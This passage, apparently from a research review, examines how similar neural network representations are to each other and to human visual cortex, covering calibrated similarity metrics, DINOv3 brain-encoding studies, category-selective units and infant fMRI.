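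| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the network or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. Global convergence is therefore still an open question. But the fixed-layer trends are also fragile. For BLOOMZ at mid depth, leaving out a step that clips extreme activations reversed the trends for both CKA and shared neighbours. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend.

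The measured overlap also depends on the number of pictures. With ten neighbours per picture, the typical overlap between image and language networks fell from 9.1% among 256 pictures to 0.85% among 16,384. The overlap expected by chance also fell, from 3.9% to 0.06%, so even the lower figure is about fourteen times chance. Koepke and colleagues had taken a similar drop as a sign that the shared structure is coarse. Shi and colleagues attribute it at least partly to scale, because the ten nearest of 16,384 pictures form a much tighter neighbourhood than the ten nearest of 256. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stayed stable. Image and language networks thus share real structure, but a picture's closest neighbours mostly differ between them.

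Different training objectives could explain why neighbours agree better than distances. In a small theoretical model, Shi and colleagues proved that two contrastive losses lead to the same order of distances but different sizes. If one learner ends with the squared distance $D$, the other ends with

$$2\big(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\big),$$

where $t$ is a temperature. This function compresses long distances and leaves every neighbour in place. It does not explain the real networks, however. Allowing any such rescaling, beyond a simple linear one, accounted for about 0.1% or less of the typical mismatch in squared distances between image and language networks.

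### Same output, different internals

Two networks can perform a task equally well even if their codes score low on all of these similarity measures. The decoder of a linear autoencoder can undo any invertible change to the code, so the task doesn't determine the distances in the code. A linear probe can still read the same information from either network's code. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs met their criteria for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, whatever the amount of training data. With a small penalty on large weights, runs agreed reliably once there were at least 4,096 training examples.

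Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe a more serious difference in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They studied tiny networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so each unit's activity across all positions is itself a picture that researchers can look at. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked and the program bred new networks from the ones that drew them. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

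The two skulls look the same. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or close one eye. In the trained network, the units show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only in the output. Changing its weights distorts the skull in ways that have no recognisable meaning. Kumar and colleagues call such a code *fractured*, because separate parts of the network handle what should be one regularity, and *entangled*, because changing one feature also disturbs others. A rotation of the code does not seem to explain the difference, since the trained network also looked disordered along its principal components, and moving its weights in random directions distorted the skull as well.

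This shows that networks with the same outputs can differ internally. It is unclear how often this happens in large networks. The main evidence comes from supervised training on the pixel colours of a few single images, not from self-supervised networks. The trained network also had to use an architecture derived from the bred one, which may have suited it less well. For language models, Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, which correctly counted nine pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts but counted nine chickens, ducks and geese as ten. GPT-3 is an old model, and its answers do not show how it counts.

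An image network would have the corresponding fault if it represented dogs with several unconnected codes, each active in different surroundings. Training a probe only on dogs indoors and testing it on dogs in snow would be more likely to expose this than training it on all kinds of dog pictures.

### DINOv3 and the adult visual cortex

Self-supervised networks can be compared with the brain, which nobody trained by gradient descent. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch to find out what makes such a network resemble the human visual system. DINOv3 learns without captions or labels, so the network must develop any resemblance without words.

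They applied encoding models to two kinds of recording. Functional MRI data, which show where activity occurs, came from eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which show when activity occurs by measuring magnetic fields outside the head, came from four people who viewed 22,500 photographs. The best-predicted voxel had a correlation of 0.45, but the average over all voxels was about 0.1.

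The network's order of processing also matched the brain's. Its early layers best predicted the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and later layers tended to predict regions further from it ($r = 0.38$). Early layers also matched the earliest MEG responses, and later layers matched later responses ($r = 0.96$).

The eight versions allowed the researchers to vary one factor at a time:

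- **Amount of training.** Training roughly tripled the average encoding score. Half of the final score was there after 2% of the training. Early visual areas reached half of their final score first, and prefrontal areas needed far more training.
- **Size.** Going from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the average score from 0.096 to 0.107. Most of the gain was in higher areas.
- **Type of image.** Three networks of the same size each learned from 10 million images. One received ordinary photographs, one satellite images and one microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the one trained on photographs matched the brain best in most regions, including the primary visual cortex.

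A fiftyfold increase in size raised the score by only about a tenth, much less than training did. The result for satellite and cell images suggests that part of the match comes from statistics that very different images share, such as those of edges and textures, and that the rest depends on training on images of the kinds of things people see.

The brain areas that the network took longest to match are also those that expand most between infancy and adulthood ($r = 0.88$) and contain the least myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres ($r = -0.85$). Raugel and colleagues suggest that the order of learning in the network may model the development of the cortex. But the time to match also correlates with distance from the primary visual cortex ($r = 0.91$), so the other correlations may largely reflect that gradient. All the recordings came from adults. The study also covers only one family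 of networks, and training with other objectives might give a different order.

### Do learning signals match as well?

During training, *backpropagation* computes how a small change to each activation would affect the loss, working from the output back to the first layer. These values, called gradients, determine how the weights change. Nobody knows whether the brain does something similar. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, May 2026) uses gradients instead of activations in its encoding models. If the brain sent such signals back through its visual areas, gradients should match brain responses later than activations do, and the gradients of the deepest layers should match first.

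Gradients from all eight networks tested, including a small DINOv3, predicted both fMRI and MEG responses. They improved on predictions from activations alone, mainly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after a picture appeared. However, the order in which layers matched the brain did not fit backpropagation through the visual hierarchy. In DINOv3, the gradients of all layers matched the MEG signal best at the same moment, which was also when the last layer's activations matched it best. Gradients from deep layers tended to fit early visual areas and those from shallow layers higher areas, the reverse of what backpropagation would produce.

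Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and networks may share content but probably learn it by different mechanisms. The result is also a reason to be cautious about encoding scores. A gradient depends on the picture and so carries information about it, which a regression can use to predict brain activity even if the brain computes nothing like a gradient.

### Units for faces, bodies, scenes and words

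The human visual cortex has regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. One explanation is that evolution or special training provided a separate module for each. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, tested whether a general objective is enough to produce this selectivity. They trained a convolutional network on ImageNet without labels, using the Barlow Twins loss, which makes the codes of two altered views of a picture agree and keeps the dimensions of the code independent of each other.

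To find selective units, they showed the network the same pictures that researchers use to locate these regions in the brain. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units preferred one of the four categories. In an untrained network, 14.6% did, but their preferences were weaker and did not carry over to a second set of pictures.

Prince and colleagues then set all the units of one type to zero, much as a brain injury might silence a region, and measured how well a readout still recognised the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Removing the face units lowered accuracy by 53 percentage points on the ten categories that depended on them most, while removing the scene units left accuracy on those ten almost unchanged. ImageNet has no category for faces, and the face units mattered most for dog breeds and for objects often pictured with people, such as seat belts and cradles. The body units mattered for animals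 and clothing, the scene units for places and large objects, and the word units for insects, padlocks and wallets. Removing the same number of random units had no such selective effect.

These removals show that different kinds of content take different routes through the network. But because the readout was trained on labels, the removals do not show how much each group contributes to the network's own training objective.

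For the comparison with the brain, Prince and colleagues restricted the encoding models heavily. Only face units could predict face regions, only scene units could predict scene regions, and so on, and all weights had to be positive and mostly zero. On 515 new pictures, the average correlations with the measured responses were:

| Brain region | Individual responses | Dissimilarities between pictures |
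|---|---|---|
| Faces (fusiform face area) | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Scenes (parahippocampal place area) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Bodies (extrastriate body area) | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Words (visual word form area) | 0.28 | 0.41 |

Selective units in an untrained network and simple image statistics did much worse. A network trained only to recognise people by their faces also did much worse, reaching 0.32 for individual responses in the face area. A code that distinguishes faces from everything else seems to match that area better than one specialised in distinguishing individual faces.

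The restrictions were essential because, with ordinary regression, every group of units predicted every region fairly well. Scene units, for example, can predict a face area through negative weights, because pictures with prominent scenes tend to lack prominent faces. Only the restricted model identified the matching units. Its results therefore support the stronger claim that particular units in the network are tuned like particular brain regions, rather than only that the two share information.

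This required no category labels, but people had chosen the pictures. The researchers stress that such units depend on the pictures a network is trained on, so a collection without faces or writing would probably not produce all four types.

### Categories in two-month-old infants

Adults have names for everything in these photographs, so language may have shaped their visual categories, but two-month-old infants don't yet have these names. O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, scanned awake infants while showing them pictures that grew larger to hold their attention. After excluding scans with too much movement, they analysed 101 infants at two months, 44 at nine months, and 17 adults for comparison. The 36 pictures showed 12 kinds of thing, such as animals and household objects, each from three viewpoints.

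RSA suits such data because infants' and adults' voxels don't have to be matched, as long as both groups respond to the same pictures. The researchers compared the dissimilarities in each region with an idealised table in which, for instance, all animate things are alike and differ from all inanimate things. They also removed the influence of each picture's size, elongation, colour and compactness.

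| Ventral visual cortex | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with animate/inanimate | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Match with large/small objects | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Match with adult pattern | 0.58 | 0.65 | – |

Categories were thus present in the ventral cortex at two months, well before infants' looking behaviour shows them. Another object-sensitive region, on the side of the brain, matched the adult pattern much less (0.12 at two months and 0.30 at nine months). Researchers usually place this region earlier in visual processing than the ventral areas, so categories do not simply develop in order from the first stage of vision to the last.

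These results describe the group as a whole. Correlations between single pairs of infants ranged from −1 to 1, so the researchers averaged over thousands of pairs. In the ventral cortex at two months, these averages all lay within 0.01 of zero, although their pattern was fairly similar in different halves of the group. Controlling for four visual properties leaves many others, such as the curved outlines and textures of animals, that could help to separate animate from inanimate things. A category based on such properties would still count as pre-symbolic in the sense used here, but not as an understanding of what is alive.

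O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the infants with a deep neural network. The network's arrangement of the pictures aligned with the infants', and the researchers infer that the features behind the infants' categories can be learned from the statistics of visual input. The match does not show that infants do learn them this way. A two-month-old has both some visual experience and a brain shaped by evolution, and the features could come from either or both.

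A shorter report from the same project, *Models trained on infant views are more predictive of infant visual cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the training pictures matter. It compared CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned web images, with a network that learned from 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances recorded by one child's head camera. The network trained on the child's recordings matched the two-month-olds' ventral cortex better, while CLIP matched the adults' better.

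Both networks were trained with text, and they differ greatly in the amount of training as well as in what their pictures show. CLIP could fit infants less well because it has learned more, rather than because its pictures differ from what a child sees. DINO networks trained on the same kind of head-camera video already exist. Comparing one of them with a DINO network trained on the same number of web images would remove both the text and the difference in the amount of training data.

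### What a high brain score implies

Suppose a network's code has two units, $u_1 = z_1$ and $u_2 = z_2/10$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and have equal variance. Suppose also that a voxel responds only to $z_2$. With enough data and a small penalty on the weights, an encoding model multiplies the second unit by 10 and predicts the voxel almost perfectly. But $z_2$ accounts for only about 1% of the squared distances in the network, so the RSA score would be close to zero.

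A high encoding score therefore implies that a weighted sum of the network's activations tracks something that also varies in the cortex. This may play a small part in the network, or may just correlate with what the cortex responds to. In ordinary photographs, faces appear with skin, hair and shoulders, so a network that represented only these could predict the responses of a face area quite well. Pictures that separate faces from these features, such as faces made of fruit, would test the match more strictly. A high RSA or CKA score is evidence that the two systems arrange their representations more similarly, but it does not show whether they compute or use that arrangement in the same way.

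Low or moderate scores are hard to interpret too, because a brain does not match even itself perfectly. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) learned a separate code for each of eight people from fMRI responses to repeated pictures, then searched for a rotation from one person's code to another's without using any picture that both had seen. The rotated code picked out the right picture 78% of the time on 515 shared pictures kept for testing, against 0.2% by chance, yet RSA between people was only 0.63.

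For the two participants with the most reliable data, the code from one viewing identified the same picture in another viewing by the same person at least 98% of the time, but RSA between the viewings was only about 0.6. The encoder had learned to make repeated viewings of a picture similar and different pictures distinct, which favours identification over preserving exact distances. For data like these, an RSA of 0.6 between a network and a brain would be about as high as the RSA between two viewings by the same person.
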